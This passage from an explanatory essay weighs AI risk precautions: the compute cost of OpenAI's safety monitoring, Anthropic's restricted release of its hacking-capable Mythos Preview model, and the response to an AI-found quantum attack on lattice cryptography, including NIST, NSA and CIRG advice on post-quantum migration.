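Better evidence might narrow the range of p, but the two sides would still have to agree on what a month of safety work achieves, which nobody has measured. At Vesuvius, scientists could at least simulate how far the flows would travel.

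Smaller precautions are easier to justify. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. Over a year, that equals 73 days of the same work's computing, compared with about 25 days for OpenAI's two pauses together. The monitoring is still probably easier for the company to accept, because it doesn't stop work while competitors continue. During the summer pause, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down.

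*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing most of the risk management work before the final training run, when changing the plan is less burdensome.

### Holding a model back

Anthropic took a less disruptive step than a pause in April 2026, when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to find and repair flaws in their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

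Anthropic had a clear trigger and full authority over its own product, and it could keep developing the model and working with customers. The restriction also gave defenders some lead time, provided they could use it. But finding flaws was faster than fixing them. In a critical review in November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the 4,866 may have been fixed without anyone updating the ledger, but the repairs still needed much more than nine weeks.

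One company's restraint also delays access only until a competitor releases something similar. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which suggests that Anthropic alone could have delayed others' access to such abilities by roughly that long.

### The move to quantum-resistant cryptography

For one danger that AI has recently made more pressing, it is much clearer who would own the response, and acting would cost much less. Most encryption in use relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with problems that should resist such a machine. Many of these problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The American standards agency NIST based its ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards on lattices with extra algebraic structure.

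On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an attack, found by an internal Claude model, on some problems of this structured kind. The attack is a quantum algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time. For a problem of size n, an exponential algorithm might take 2ⁿ steps and a quasi-polynomial one n^(log₂ n). When n is 1,000, that is about 10³⁰¹ steps against 10³⁰. These formulas illustrate only how the work grows. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs vastly more computation against the NIST standards than earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The result means that longer keys would add less security than people had thought.

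The response was quick. Anthropic had shown its results to several members of the group two weeks early, so an expert assessment came out on the day of publication. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. A day later NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards, but told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition, starting with their most critical systems. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) names Amazon, Apple and OpenAI among the companies that joined the call.

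The response to quantum risk resembles the year 2000 repairs. NIST owns the standards, each organisation owns its systems, and the remedy is a software change that most of them will need anyway. There are also deadlines, such as the US government's 2022 goal of removing most of the quantum risk from its systems by 2035.

But officials chose 2035 without knowing when the danger will arrive, whereas the year 2000 was itself the date of the danger. Some of the harm can also start before a capable quantum computer exists, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. According to the cryptographer Michele Mosca, if data must stay secret for x years, the migration takes y years and the computer arrives in z years, an organisation is already late when x + y > z. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs five to change its systems is late if the computer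 arrives in less than 25 years.

Despite the new attack, CIRG advises organisations against waiting for better standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the attack needs. It recommends using the highest security level each application can support, and using hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that a flaw in one need not expose the data. It also recommends designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly, and developing more standards based on other kinds of problem, even if they are less efficient. These precautions make sense whichever scheme turns out to be weak, so organisations can act before the experts agree on the danger.

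The warning was confusing. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) describes how rumours that no encryption was safe spread after the press reported Anthropic's papers and the NSA's request together. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI explained that the NSA had been referring to separate weaknesses their researchers had found. The White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat", and there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use. The companies have not published the separate weaknesses, so the people who have to pay for a faster migration must trust the NSA's claim that it is urgent.
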